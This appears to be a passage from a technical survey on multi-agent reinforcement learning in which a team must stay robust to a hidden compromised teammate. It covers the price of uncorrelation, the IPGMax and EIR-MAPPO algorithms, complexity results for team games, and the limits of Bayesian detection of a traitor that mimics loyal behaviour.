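Basilico and colleagues measure the loss as the guarantee with shared randomness divided by the guarantee without it. They call this ratio the price of uncorrelation. With k loyal members, m actions for each player and payoffs between 0 and 1, the ratio is at most m^(k−1).

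This limit is the best possible. Suppose each player has m actions, and the team scores 1 only if all k loyal members and the adversary pick the same one. A coordinated team can pick one shared action uniformly at random and score with probability 1/m. Members who choose independently can do no better than pick uniformly, so they all match the adversary with probability only 1/m^k.

| Loyal members | Actions each | Guarantee with a shared coin | Guarantee without | Ratio |
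|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| **3** | 2 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 4 |
| **4** | 3 | 1/3 | 1/81 | 27 |
| **9** | 2 | 1/2 | 1/512 | 256 |

To prove that the loss is never larger, Basilico and colleagues turn a coordinated plan into separate policies. One member plays each action with the same probability as in the plan. Every other member chooses uniformly among the actions it uses in the plan. Each joint action in the plan then keeps at least 1/m^(k−1) of its original probability. Since no payoff is negative, the team keeps at least that fraction of its guarantee.

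If each member separately plays each action as often as in the coordinated plan, the guarantee can be much lower than with Basilico and colleagues' conversion. In a modified version of the example, the team scores only 1/9 when the loyal members agree on 0 and the traitor plays 1. The best coordinated plan is then "both play 0" 90% of the time and "both play 1" 10% of the time, which guarantees 0.1. If each member separately plays 1 with probability 0.1, they both play 1 only 1% of the time, and the guarantee falls to 0.01. The conversion guarantees 0.05. The best separate policies each play 1 with probability 1/4 and guarantee 0.0625.

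A designer could make this mistake by training one central policy and then splitting it among the members. Nobody has tested how often this happens in RARL, but based on the arithmetic, it is probably better to train the separate policies directly.

Schulman and Vazirani (2019), in *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games*, measure the loss as a difference. Their duality gap is the min-max value minus the max-min value. For two teams of k players with two actions each and payoffs between −1 and 1, the largest possible gap is exactly

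2(1 − 2^(1−k))

This is 0 for single players, 1 for teams of two and 1.875 for teams of five, when the range of payoffs is only 2.

They split the gap into what each team loses by not coordinating. A lone traitor has nobody to coordinate with, so the whole gap is the loyal side's loss. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, they bound this loss at v(1 − m^(1−k)), where v is the guarantee with a shared coin. The loyal team therefore keeps at least v/m^(k−1), which agrees with Basilico and colleagues' bound. In the three-member game, v = 1/2 and the loss is 1/4, the largest possible for a game of its size and value.

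Against a team that has fixed its policies, several traitors who cannot coordinate are as dangerous as traitors who can, because their worst attack can be deterministic and so needs no shared randomness. Their lack of coordination can change the min-max value, but it does not change the loyal members' guarantee.

Typical losses may be much smaller than these bounds. Basilico and colleagues generated games with random payoffs and found average ratios close to 1, even with four teammates. For two teammates the ratio settled at about 1.15 as the number of actions grew. However, many cooperative tasks require teammates to match each other exactly, and games with random payoffs rarely do. They also tried more structured kinds of game, and in one of these, a model of competing firms, coordination seemed to matter more as the number of actions grew.

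The loss also depends on how much damage the adversary can do. Orzech and Rinard (2023), in *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games*, studied teams that travel through a network while opponents raise the cost of some roads. They prove that the ratio grows at most in proportion to the number of teammates. With five teammates and ten separate routes of equal length, the ratio is about 4.1 when the aim is to minimise total cost, compared with a general bound of 10,000. They attribute the difference to their opponents being able to slow the team down but not block a road completely. By analogy, teammates who play separately may lose less against a saboteur who can only reduce their reward than against one who can wipe it out, but this inference goes beyond the road networks they studied.

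### When the traitor can see the coin

A shared coin helps only while it stays secret. If the traitor in the example can see the coin, it plays 1 along with the others on heads and plays 0 on tails. The team then always scores 0, worse than the 1/4 it would get from private coins.

If the traitor sees the shared coin with probability c, and the loyal members cannot tell whether it has, the shared coin guarantees (1 − c)/2. This is better than private coins only if c is below one half.

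Teammates can share randomness without communicating during the task. Farina describes a team that prepares several plans in advance and then uses a common signal, such as a clock, to choose the same one. An outside opponent may see the clock without knowing which plan each reading selects. A compromised teammate may have been present at the planning, or may run the same software with the same random seed, so it is more likely than an outside opponent to know the team's shared randomness. This is an inference from how teams share information, and no experiment has tested it.

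*Towards convergence to Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games* (Kalogiannis, Panageas and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2023) lists situations in which advance coordination may be impossible or make little sense. These include games where random signals are unreliable or visible to the opponents, and games where players don't know beforehand who shares their goal. A team with a hidden traitor can face both problems at once.

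A designer could give every possible loyal group its own secret coin. In the three-member team, each pair would share a coin that the third member could not see. But members 1 and 2 would not know to use theirs unless they knew that member 3 was the traitor.

### When nothing is lost

Teammates can act independently without weakening their guarantee if a deterministic joint policy achieves the best coordinated guarantee, because each teammate can carry out its part without randomizing. This is true in the earlier case where a fault occasionally replaces the whole joint action, provided that all teammates see the state.

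The team also loses nothing by playing separately when only one loyal member needs to randomise. If the team in the example scored whenever member 1 differed from member 3, member 1 could guarantee 1/2 alone by flipping a private coin.

A shared coin no longer helps the team if the traitor sees the others' actions before choosing its own. In the three-member game, the team can then guarantee only 0, with or without the coin.

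Schulman and Vazirani left open which natural conditions keep the gap small in general. A designer can sometimes keep it small by adding a fallback that does not depend on the compromised member. Suppose members 1 and 2 can also both choose a safe action that scores 0.4 whatever the traitor does. Their guarantee without a shared coin rises from 0.25 to 0.4, while their guarantee with one stays at 0.5. If the safe action scores 0.6, it is the best plan with or without the coin, so the team no longer needs it.

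## Which algorithms reach an equilibrium when a team faces a known adversary

Computing a team's best guarantee is intractable in general, but finding some Nash equilibrium against a single known adversary is much easier. Kalogiannis and colleagues gave the first efficient algorithm for finding one in games with many steps. It closely resembles RARL's training loop, except that each teammate learns on its own. The equilibrium it reaches may still guarantee the team far less than its best policies would.

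### The game

An adversarial team Markov game has these parts:

- a finite set of states, which every player observes
- n teammates, where teammate k has a finite set of actions Aₖ
- one adversary with a finite set of actions B
- the adversary's reward r(s, **a**, b), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the state, the team's joint action **a** and the adversary's action b
- a reward of −r(s, **a**, b)/n for each teammate, so that all the rewards add up to zero
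- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, **a**, b) and a discount factor γ
- a starting distribution ρ that gives every state some chance of coming first.

Policies depend only on the current state, and the teammates draw their actions independently. In an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing only its own policy.

If the team has only one member, the game is the two-player zero-sum Markov game of RARL. If the adversary has only one action, the game is purely cooperative. The results also cover teammates with different rewards, as long as a single function tracks what each teammate gains or loses by changing its own policy.

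### IPGMax step by step

Kalogiannis and colleagues call their algorithm Independent Policy GradientMax, or IPGMax:

1. Give each teammate any starting policy.
2. Compute the adversary's best response to the team's current policies.
3. Hold that response fixed. Each teammate works out how the team's return changes with its own action probabilities and takes a small step in the direction that improves it. If the new numbers are not valid probabilities, it uses the nearest ones that are.
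4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then pick one of the rounds and keep the team's policies from it.
5. Solve a linear program to find the adversary's equilibrium policy.

As in the double loop for linear systems, the adversary finishes learning before the team takes each step.

In the three-member game, members 1 and 2 score when they match each other and the traitor, member 3, differs. Suppose the loyal members play 1 with probabilities p and q, both starting at 0.6. They score with probability 0.36 if the traitor plays 0 and 0.16 if it plays 1, so the traitor plays 1. The probability of scoring is then (1 − p)(1 − q), and its slope in p is −(1 − q) = −0.4. With a step size of 0.1, one gradient step lowers p by 0.04 to 0.56, and q falls by the same amount.

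| Steps taken | p and q | Traitor's best response | Slope for each member | Team's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.6 | Play 1 | −0.4 | 0.16 |
| **1** | 0.56 | Play 1 | −0.44 | 0.194 |
| **2** | 0.516 | Play 1 | −0.484 | 0.234 |
| **3** | 0.468 | Play 0 | +0.468 | 0.219 |

The best that separate policies can guarantee is 0.25, at p = q = 0.5. The third step overshoots this point, so the traitor switches to 0 and the members raise p and q again. After that, p and q keep crossing 0.5, and the guarantee stays between about 0.20 and 0.25. With a step size of 0.01, the guarantee would stay above 0.245 once p and q reached 0.5.

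Suppose both members start by always playing 1. The traitor also plays 1, and the slope −(1 − q) is zero for both members. Neither changes its policy, so the guarantee stays at 0. IPGMax has still reached an equilibrium, as intended, because these policies are part of the useless equilibrium described earlier.

This trap is easy to escape: from a start of 0.99, the distance from 1 grows by 10% per step, and the members get close to 0.5 after about 41 steps. Other traps catch the team from a wider range of starts. In the earlier game with two doors, where the team earns 2 for meeting at door B and 1 for meeting at door A, one member's slope towards B is 3q − 1, where q is the other's probability of choosing B. If both start at 0.3, the slope is −0.1 and both drift to door A, the worse one. A designer should therefore run the algorithm from several starts and keep the team with the highest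 guarantee.

### Finding the adversary's equilibrium policy

The traitor's last best response is usually not its equilibrium policy. At p = q = 0.516, its best response is to always play 1, but member 1 could then raise the score from 0.234 to 0.484 by always playing 0. In an equilibrium, the traitor has to randomise so that neither member can raise the score by changing its own policy.

Anagnostides and colleagues give a linear program that finds such a policy in one-step games. The program considers the highest score each member could reach by changing only its own policy, and chooses the adversary's probabilities to make the sum of these scores as small as possible.

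In the example, suppose the traitor plays 1 with probability w. Member 1 then scores 0.484w by always playing 0 and 0.516(1 − w) by always playing 1. The traitor minimizes the larger of these scores by making them equal, at w = 0.516. Each member's expected score is then 0.2497 whatever it does. The traitor could still lower the score to 0.234 by always playing 1, so after two steps the players are within about 0.015 of an equilibrium.

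A designer who only wants a robust team could skip this calculation, because the team's guarantee depends only on its own policies. The linear program helps check that no member could do better by changing its policy alone.

### Why the proof is harder than for two players

Gradient methods work well for a single agent because of gradient dominance, which means that if no small change to the agent's policy would help much, no large change would either. The same holds for each teammate when the others' policies are fixed, so a teammate whose gradient is near zero is close to its best response.

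It fails for the team as a whole. When the two members both start at 1, both slopes are zero, yet the members would score 1 against that traitor if they switched to 0 together.

In a two-player game, a protagonist that cannot improve its guarantee by small changes already has the best possible guarantee. Shapley's theorem then implies that the adversary has a policy that forms an equilibrium with the protagonist's. A team that cannot improve its guarantee by small changes can still be well below its best, so Kalogiannis and colleagues need another way to show that the adversary has a policy that forms an equilibrium with the team's.

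The proof also needs a definition of "stop" that doesn't require a zero slope, because a team's guarantee has sharp ridges. In the example, the slope for each member jumps from +0.5 to −0.5 as the pair crosses p = q = 0.5, and it is never zero at the top. The proof therefore considers moves to any other policies, with a penalty proportional to the square of the distance. If the best move under this penalty is shorter than ε, the team is nearly stationary. The guarantee after the best move, minus the penalty, is a smoothed version of the original guarantee known as the Moreau envelope.

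In one-step games, Anagnostides and colleagues show that this smoothed guarantee rises by at least an amount proportional to ε⁴ in every round until the players reach an approximate equilibrium. It follows, though they do not say so, that the team's final guarantee is at worst slightly below its starting one. If a designer already has decent separate policies, starting IPGMax from them is safer than starting at random.

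The last part of the proof extends von Stengel and Koller's result that, for any team-maxmin profile, the adversary has a strategy that forms an equilibrium with it. Their argument only used the fact that small changes to the team's strategies could not raise its guaranteed payoff. This is also true at a nearly stationary point, so the team does not need to find its best policies, which is intractable.

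For one-step games, this follows from the standard theory of linear programs. In games with many steps, the value of each state depends on the product of the teammates' policies, and the constraints are no longer convex. The adversary's policy comes from the Lagrange multipliers, which measure how strongly each constraint limits the solution. In a nonconvex problem, suitable multipliers may not exist. Kalogiannis and colleagues prove that they exist in this game, and that a linear program of manageable size can recover an approximate equilibrium policy from them.

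### How long it takes

The number of rounds in the proof is

T = 512 · S⁸ · D⁴ · (A₁ + … + Aₙ + B)⁴ / (ε⁴ (1 − γ)¹²)

Here S is the number of states, and Aₖ and B now stand for numbers of actions. D measures how much more often the players can visit a state than start in it. Halving the error multiplies T by 16, and doubling S multiplies it by 256.

The number of actions enters as a sum over the players. For the earlier team of ten with five actions each, facing an adversary that also has five, the sum is 55, whereas a central controller would have to choose among nearly ten million joint actions. Writing down the reward for each joint action would still take too long for a large team, so the analysis assumes a simulator that supplies the expected values directly.

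The bound is far from practical. The three-member game has one state, one step and six actions in total, yet for ε = 0.1 the formula gives about 6.6 billion rounds with a step size of about 0.0000014. The calculation by hand needed only two steps of size 0.1. The bound is useful because it grows only polynomially with each part of the problem.

The proof also shows only that some round is nearly stationary, which may not be the last. A designer can look for such a round by checking a few drawn at random. The number of draws needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the permitted chance of finding none.

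### Learning from sampled rewards

IPGMax needs the game's full reward and transition rules, mainly for its final linear program, whereas RARL's players learn from trials. *Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Yan and Panageas, 2024) gives an algorithm that also learns from trials but still provably finds an ε-approximate equilibrium. Each player sees the state and its own reward but not the others' actions. The numbers of rounds and samples needed are polynomial in 1/ε and in the sum of the players' action counts.

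Their main idea is to make the adversary's best response change smoothly. They describe the adversary's behaviour by its visits, λ(s, b), the expected discounted number of times it takes action b in state s. With the team's policies held fixed, the adversary's return is a simple weighted sum of these visits. They then subtract a small penalty,

(κ/2) · Σ λ(s, b)²

where the sum runs over all states and adversary actions. (They write ν for κ, but ν is the adversary's policy here.) The penalty grows when the adversary concentrates on a few actions, so it prefers to spread them out. It also leaves the adversary with exactly one best response, which removes the ridges in the team's guarantee.

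In the three-member game with κ = 0.1, the traitor's best response is to play 1 with probability 0.5 + 5(p + q − 1), cut off at 0 and 1. At p = q = 0.516, it plays 1 with probability 0.66 instead of always. Each loyal member's slope is then 0.516 − 0.66 = −0.144, and a step of size 0.1 moves p and q to 0.5016. Without the penalty, the same step overshot to 0.468. At p = q = 0.5, the traitor plays 1 with probability 0.5, which is its equilibrium policy, so the algorithm no longer needs a linear program.

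A larger κ gives a smoother problem but a less accurate adversary, so κ has to shrink as the permitted error does. As κ shrinks, the slopes can again change sharply. Even with the penalty, they may change in proportion to the square root of a change in the team's policies, so a policy change one hundredth as large may change the slopes by a tenth as much. Standard convergence results assume a smoother problem than this, so Kalogiannis and colleagues had to prove a new one.

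The full algorithm starts with every teammate choosing actions uniformly at random. In each round, the adversary trains against the current team until its penalised response is nearly optimal. Each teammate then estimates its own gradient from a batch of trials and takes one step. Every player takes each action with at least a small probability, because otherwise the estimates would be too noisy.

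The players still have to take turns learning, but they need no other coordination. The 2024 paper leaves open whether they could all learn at once if the team learned more slowly than the adversary, as Daskalakis and colleagues showed for two players. Turn-taking is a small burden when training a team in a simulator, because the designer controls the simulated adversary and can pause the team while the adversary learns. It would matter more for a deployed team that had to adapt to a real attacker.

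### The limit on precision

Both algorithms take time polynomial in 1/ε, where ε is the error. That is fine for an error of 1% but not for ten decimal places, because IPGMax's bound grows 10,000-fold with each extra digit of accuracy. For one-step two-player games, linear programming needs only modest extra computation per digit.

Anagnostides and colleagues explain why team games probably have no such method. They prove that finding an approximate equilibrium against one adversary is complete for continuous local search (CLS), a class of problems that is the overlap of two larger classes, PLS and PPAD. PLS problems have a solution because a search that keeps improving has to stop somewhere, while a fixed-point argument guarantees a solution to PPAD problems, as it does for Nash equilibria in general games. A typical CLS problem is to find a point where gradient descent stops.

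"Complete" means that the problem belongs to CLS and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. An algorithm that solved it in time polynomial in the number of digits would therefore make every CLS problem efficiently solvable, which researchers consider unlikely. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, cite evidence from cryptography that CLS contains hard problems.

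The original proof of hardness needed many teammates. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) shows that two teammates and one adversary are enough if they have many actions. The proof starts from a two-player game with a shared payoff, in which finding an equilibrium where both players use the same policy was already known to be CLS-complete. It then adds an adversary who can either bet that one teammate uses a particular action more often than the other does, or take a safe payoff. If the teammates' policies differ noticeably, the adversary wins a bet, so in equilibrium the two policies almost match. The adversary then nearly always takes the safe payoff and barely affects the two-player game. Any fast, precise method for the three-player game would therefore also solve the two-player problem.

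The same paper gives a three-player game with two actions per player and rational payoffs. Its only equilibrium uses irrational probabilities, with one teammate playing its second action with probability (9√3 − 11)/600, or about 0.0076. An algorithm that outputs fractions can therefore only approximate this equilibrium.

Finding an equilibrium can be hard even without an adversary. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan prove that it is CLS-complete in adversary-free networks where each player has two actions and shares a payoff with each neighbour. These limits on precision are mostly theoretical for RARL, because errors from sampling and the simulator will usually be larger than an error in the tenth decimal place.

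### When both sides are teams

Several traitors who act independently form a second team, which makes the problem much harder. Kalogiannis and colleagues demonstrate this difficulty with a game between two teams of two, in which every player picks heads or tails. If teammates agree on both teams, the teams play matching pennies for a stake of 1. If teammates agree on only one team, that team wins ω, a number between 0 and 1, from the other. If teammates agree on neither team, nobody wins.

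The only equilibrium is for all four players to toss fair coins. Kalogiannis and colleagues prove that gradient descent-ascent, in which all players follow their own gradients at the same time, has zero probability of reaching it from a random start. The same is true of three refinements designed to stop players from cycling: optimistic gradient descent-ascent, the extragradient method and optimistic multiplicative weights.

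A short calculation shows that the basic method makes all four policies spiral away from the fair coins. If one member leans slightly towards heads, its teammate gains by leaning the same way, because the team is rewarded for agreeing. Their leanings reinforce each other and make the team predictable. The opponents exploit this and start to lean together too. For very small steps, the spiral grows at a rate proportional to ω. Averaging the policies over time doesn't reliably help. In a slightly altered version of the game, the averages settled on policies that were not an equilibrium.

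Kalogiannis and colleagues propose a correction. Each player keeps a slowly moving estimate of where its policy will settle, and a feedback term pulls the policy towards that estimate. The corrected method converges in the coin game, but the proof requires the players to start near the equilibrium. For other games, the proof also requires a condition that a designer may be unable to check without knowing the equilibrium.

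More recent hardness results imply that two-team games have no counterpart of IPGMax that is polynomial in 1/ε, unless every PPAD problem has a fast algorithm. In 2023 Anagnostides and colleagues conjectured that finding an approximate equilibrium between two large teams is PPAD-complete, and *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) reports that researchers have since proved PPAD-completeness for team zero-sum games. In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) proved PPAD-hardness even for polymatrix games, where each payoff is a sum of payoffs from pairs of players, and for moderate errors as well as tiny ones.

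According to *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries* (2024), the problem of finding an equilibrium stays in CLS if the adversaries' payoffs do not depend on one another's actions. This result covers only polymatrix games.

In a general min-max problem, one side chooses numbers to lower a function and the other chooses numbers to raise it. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proves that finding even a local solution is PPAD-hard when neither side's choices restrict the other's. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026) rules out any efficient gradient-descent-type method for such problems. IPGMax avoids these limits only because team games with one adversary have extra structure, which a neural-network version of RARL may lack.

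Anagnostides and colleagues show that if both sides run the same deterministic method from the same starting point and update simultaneously, they cannot always reach an equilibrium of a min-max problem in polynomial time, unless PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time. This result does not apply to IPGMax, which treats the two sides differently, or to methods such as RARL, in which the two sides take turns updating.

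One corollary in the 2025 paper, about large permitted errors, needs the stronger assumption that the standard PPAD problem takes close to exponential time to solve. This assumption, called the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD, differs from the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns the logic problem 3-SAT. The other hardness results described here assume neither hypothesis.

### What a compromised teammate changes

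IPGMax's guarantee also holds for a team with a traitor if the game meets the definition above. Most real teams would violate at least one of four assumptions in that definition.

The assumption of one adversary is the easiest to work around, because during training a designer can treat all the imaginary traitors as a single player who chooses a joint action. Three traitors with five actions each become one adversary with 125 actions. As shown earlier, letting traitors coordinate does not lower the guarantee of a team with fixed policies. However, the computation required grows quickly with the number of traitors.

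The algorithms also require a finite set of states, which is a more serious restriction. They store a separate probability for every action in every state, but a robot's joint angles and velocities take infinitely many values. Dividing those values into a grid would make S enormous, and the bound grows with the eighth power of S. The proofs no longer apply if neural networks replace the stored table of probabilities, and nobody has shown experimentally that IPGMax's way of taking turns helps a team of neural networks against a traitor.

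If the teammates see only part of the state, gradient dominance can fail even for one of them alone. Suppose a member has to choose between two doors twice, sees the same thing both times and cannot remember its first choice. It earns 2 for choosing B twice, 1 for choosing A twice and nothing otherwise. If it chooses B with probability p, its expected reward is 2p² + (1 − p)². If it starts below p = 1/3, small improvements lead it to always choose A, which earns half of what it could get. It must coordinate its own two choices, just as the two teammates at the doors must coordinate theirs. Memory would solve this case, but the policy would then depend on the whole history of observations.

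Assuming that everyone knows who the adversary is changes what the loyal members should learn. In the three-member game, members 1 and 2 should follow the fixed plan if everyone is loyal but toss coins if member 3 is the traitor. IPGMax can train policies for either case, but a member who does not know which case it is in cannot tell which policy to use. The traitor's identity is then a part of the state hidden from the loyal members.

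## Not knowing which teammate is compromised

In RARL, the disturbance always comes from outside the agent. The hopper's motors do what its policy commands, so any unexpected force must come from the adversary. But on a team that may have a hidden traitor, a loyal member must infer from partial observations which teammate, if any, is working against the team.

Research on ad hoc teamwork, which trains agents to cooperate with partners they have never met, mostly assumed that every partner is trying to help. Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly (2022) pointed out in *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries* that an adversary might secretly control one of the partners. They added that an agent may need to treat an adversary differently from a merely unskilled partner.

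### One policy for several games

If at most one member of a team of four is compromised, the team may be playing any of five games, one in which everyone is loyal and one for each possible traitor. In Li and colleagues' model, the hidden types determine which game the team is playing. The attacker knows all the types but a loyal member does not, so the loyal member needs one policy that works in every game.

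One of their test tasks shows the conflict. Two agents play 100 rounds. In one state they earn a point by choosing the same action, and in the other by choosing different actions. Two loyal agents can follow a plan and score every time. A traitor can spoil any predictable move, so a loyal agent that faces one should toss a coin, which earns 50 points on average. Suppose the partner is compromised with probability 0.1:

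| Loyal agent's policy | Points with a loyal partner | Points with a traitor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always follow the plan** | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| **Always toss a coin** | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **Follow the plan until the partner breaks it, then toss coins** | 100 | 49.5 | 94.95 |

The third policy loses the round in which the traitor first breaks the plan. If that is round 1, the agent expects 49.5 points from the other 99 rounds. This is the worst case, because a traitor that waits gives the team a point for every round it waits. The evidence in this game is unusually clear, because a loyal partner never breaks the plan.

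### Starting odds and updated odds

Li and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium, with names from the theory of Bayesian games, in which players lack information about one another. Let p(θ) be the starting probability of a combination of types θ, and let V_θ(s) be the team's expected return from state s under those types. An *ex ante* policy maximises the average over the starting odds:

Σ p(θ) · min over the adversary's policies of V_θ(s)

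An *ex interim* policy replaces p(θ) with p(θ | H), the probability of those types given the history H the member has observed. Each member updates this belief by Bayes' rule and chooses the action that is best under it.

The contrast depends on how Li and colleagues define their ex ante policy. Their definition applies the starting odds again after every history, so the policy doesn't act on updated odds. The third policy in the table has the highest average on the starting odds, yet it responds to evidence. In general, if the other players' policies are fixed, a policy with memory that earns the most over whole episodes must already act on updated odds.

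They prove that both kinds of equilibrium exist if the numbers of agents, states, observations and actions are finite. The proof uses a function that maps everyone's policies to each member's best responses. Any mixture of best responses is also a best response, and so is the limit of a series of them. Under these conditions, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one set of policies that are best responses to each other. The argument extends a 2011 result by Kardeş, Ordóñez and Hall about games with uncertain rewards and transitions, treating the traitor's choices as the uncertainty.

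The theorem does not show that the equilibrium is a good one. For example, two loyal members who always meet at the worse of two doors are still in equilibrium.

### Training a policy that updates its belief

To find such a policy, Li and colleagues adapt Shapley's value update. Their version averages over types, weighted by the current belief b, and carries the updated belief b′ into the next step:

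Q(s, **a**, b) = max over π, min over π̂ of Σ b(θ) · E[ R + γ Q(s′, **a**′, b′) ]

Here π is the loyal members' policy and π̂ is the adversary's. This update is a contraction, like Shapley's, so repeating it converges. The proof assumes a finite set of possible beliefs, but Bayes' rule can keep producing new beliefs in an endless run.

Exact updating is impossible in practice because a deployed member doesn't know the others' policies. Li and colleagues therefore train a neural network to estimate the belief from past observations. Their method, EIR-MAPPO, works as follows:

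1. Draw the types. Half of the episodes have no traitor, and in the rest each member is equally likely to be the traitor.
2. Run the episode. Loyal members act on their observations and estimated beliefs, while the adversary chooses the compromised member's actions.
3. Update the adversary after every batch of episodes.
4. After every fifth or tenth batch, depending on the task, also update the loyal policies, the critic and the belief network. The simulator knows the true types, so the belief network can learn from the correct answers.

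This is a two-speed method like those for a known adversary. Li and colleagues prove that it converges with probability 1 to an ex interim equilibrium under six assumptions:

- Both learning rates shrink in the standard way, and the loyal members' rate becomes vanishingly small compared with the adversary's.
- The value function changes smoothly.
- Training visits every combination of state, action and type infinitely often.
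- Errors in the estimates average out.
- For every combination of types, there is an equilibrium that attracts the learning process from every starting point.
- The policies' parameters stay bounded.

Much of the conclusion comes directly from the fifth assumption, which fails even in the simple matrix game. Two loyal agents that need to match can settle on both playing the first action or both playing the second. Learning stops at either outcome, so it cannot converge to the same one from every starting point.

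The experiments also depart from the first assumption. Li and colleagues found that a higher learning rate for the adversary could make training unstable, so they used fixed rates and gave the adversary more updates. The adversary learns about five or ten times faster as a result, but the proof requires the ratio of the two learning speeds to grow without limit. The theorem is therefore a reason to try two speeds, but the evidence that the method works is experimental.

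### Results on three tasks

Besides the matrix game, Li and colleagues used Level-Based Foraging, in which four agents on a 12-by-12 grid collect food that may require several of them, and the StarCraft II battle of four soldiers against three. They compared EIR-MAPPO with five other methods:

- **MAPPO** and **MADDPG**, two standard algorithms for cooperative teams
- **M3DDPG**, which trains each agent against small worst-case changes to the others' actions
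- **RMAAC**, which trains against distorted observations
- **EAR-MAPPO**, the ex ante version of their own method, without a belief network.

They also trained an ideal version, True Type, that is given the traitor's identity. After training each method with five random seeds, they froze the policies and trained a new attacker for each member in turn. Further tests used a member that acted at random, one with distorted observations, and attackers trained against a different team.

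| Task | Highest reward achievable under attack | EIR-MAPPO's lead in average reward across all the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Matrix game** | 50 | 5.81% |
| **Level-Based Foraging** | 1.0 | 5.88% |
| **StarCraft II** | 20 | 25.45% |

Against the newly trained attackers, EIR-MAPPO came close to the highest achievable reward on all three tasks and did about as well as True Type. With no attacker, it matched ordinary MAPPO, so the robustness reduced performance little or not at all.

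In the StarCraft recordings, a traitor on the MADDPG team walked away from the battle and drew two loyal soldiers after it, which left the last one facing three enemies. On the EAR-MAPPO team, a traitor moved forward as if to help, and two wounded soldiers retreated behind it. That exposed a badly wounded teammate, whom the enemy killed at once. EIR-MAPPO's soldiers instead concentrated their fire on one enemy at a time, and healthy soldiers shielded wounded ones.

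These results are better evidence for the method as a whole than for belief updating in particular. According to the published settings, none of the methods had memory in the policy network, and only EIR-MAPPO had a separate recurrent network that summarised the past. Some of its lead over EAR-MAPPO may therefore come from having memory rather than from updating beliefs. An ex ante policy with memory would be a fairer comparison. Li and colleagues also measured reward rather than how often the belief network identified the traitor.

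The experiments date from 2023, and later work has changed the setting more than it has retested the method. Sun and Wang report that in 2024 Nika and colleagues extended the framework to games in which the agents' goals need not be shared or opposed, and in which up to a set number of unknown agents may be corrupted. Sun and Wang themselves drop the starting odds and study a team that has to learn with a compromised teammate already present.

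### Do beliefs converge to the true type?

Li and colleagues' theoretical argument for updating is that, as time goes to infinity, the ex interim policy does at least as well as the ex ante policy against a worst-case adversary, whatever the true types. The key step in the proof is that each loyal member's belief converges to the truth. They cite the consistency of Bayes' rule for this step and require only a finite number of types, each with a starting probability above zero.

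Those conditions are not enough, because Bayes' rule can only tell two types apart if they produce different observations. After each move, it updates the odds that a teammate is a traitor:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the move from a traitor) / (probability of the move from a loyal member)

Suppose a teammate has a starting probability of 0.1 of being a traitor. A loyal teammate makes the expected move 95% of the time, and a traitor makes it 50% of the time. An unexpected move multiplies the odds that the teammate is a traitor by 0.5/0.05 = 10, and an expected move multiplies them by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53.

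| What the teammate has done | Belief that it is a traitor |
|---|---|
| **Nothing yet** | 0.10 |
| **One expected move** | 0.06 |
| **One unexpected move** | 0.53 |
| **Two unexpected moves** | 0.92 |

Against this careless traitor, the belief typically passes 0.99 after about eight moves, so the proof's key step holds.

Now suppose the traitor copies loyal behaviour until a decisive moment, making the expected move 95% of the time. Until then, each move is equally likely from a traitor or a loyal teammate, so the odds are multiplied by 1 each time and the belief stays at 0.1 however long the others watch.

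The result can be worse if the loyal members still assume that a traitor makes the expected move only half the time, because a traitor who copies them then lowers their suspicion. After 19 expected moves and one unexpected move, their belief that this teammate is the traitor falls to about six in a million. A belief network trained only with careless traitors has the same weakness.

Suppose, for example, that only the last step of a task gives a reward. A loyal member can rely on its teammate, for a reward of 10 if the teammate is loyal and 0 otherwise, or act alone for a reward of 4. Relying is better while the member's belief that its teammate is a traitor is below 0.6. After two unexpected moves by a traitor, the member acts alone and gets 4, but if the traitor has copied a loyal teammate perfectly for a hundred moves, the member relies on it and gets nothing, as it would have with its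 starting belief.

A worst-case adversary would copy here, because it loses nothing by behaving well before the last step. In the matrix game, by contrast, every round of good behaviour gives the team a point. Li and colleagues' attackers could wait in all three tasks, but none of those tasks was designed around a single late decision.

The proposition therefore holds only if the traitor's behaviour keeps producing evidence that distinguishes it from a loyal member, and if the ex interim team plays its best joint policy for the true types, which an equilibrium doesn't guarantee. Even then, the proposition doesn't limit how long it takes to identify the traitor, and it doesn't cover losses before that. Those early losses matter most because later rewards are discounted. With γ = 0.95, the value used in the StarCraft experiments, a reward 100 steps away counts for only 0.6% of an immediate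 one.

A traitor that copies loyal behaviour forever also escapes detection, but it does no harm. The dangerous traitor is one that can do most of its damage in a few moves. Against one like this, a team needs a policy that limits what any member can destroy at a decisive moment, however trustworthy that member has seemed. This is an inference from the example, and Li and colleagues' experiments do not test it.

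### When the traitor is present during learning

In RARL and in Li and colleagues' method, the designer supplies the adversary used in training. The simulator records what every agent actually did, and the policies are frozen before they face a real attacker. A team that keeps learning after deployment lacks this protection, because a compromised teammate can corrupt the information the others learn from.

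Much of the research on this problem concerns networks without a central trainer. Each agent sees only its own reward, and neighbouring agents exchange estimates to learn what is best for the average reward. A Byzantine agent is one that may deviate from the agreed procedure in any way, including by lying. *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* (2024) proves that when such agents may be present, no algorithm can guarantee finding a policy's value under the honest agents' average reward.

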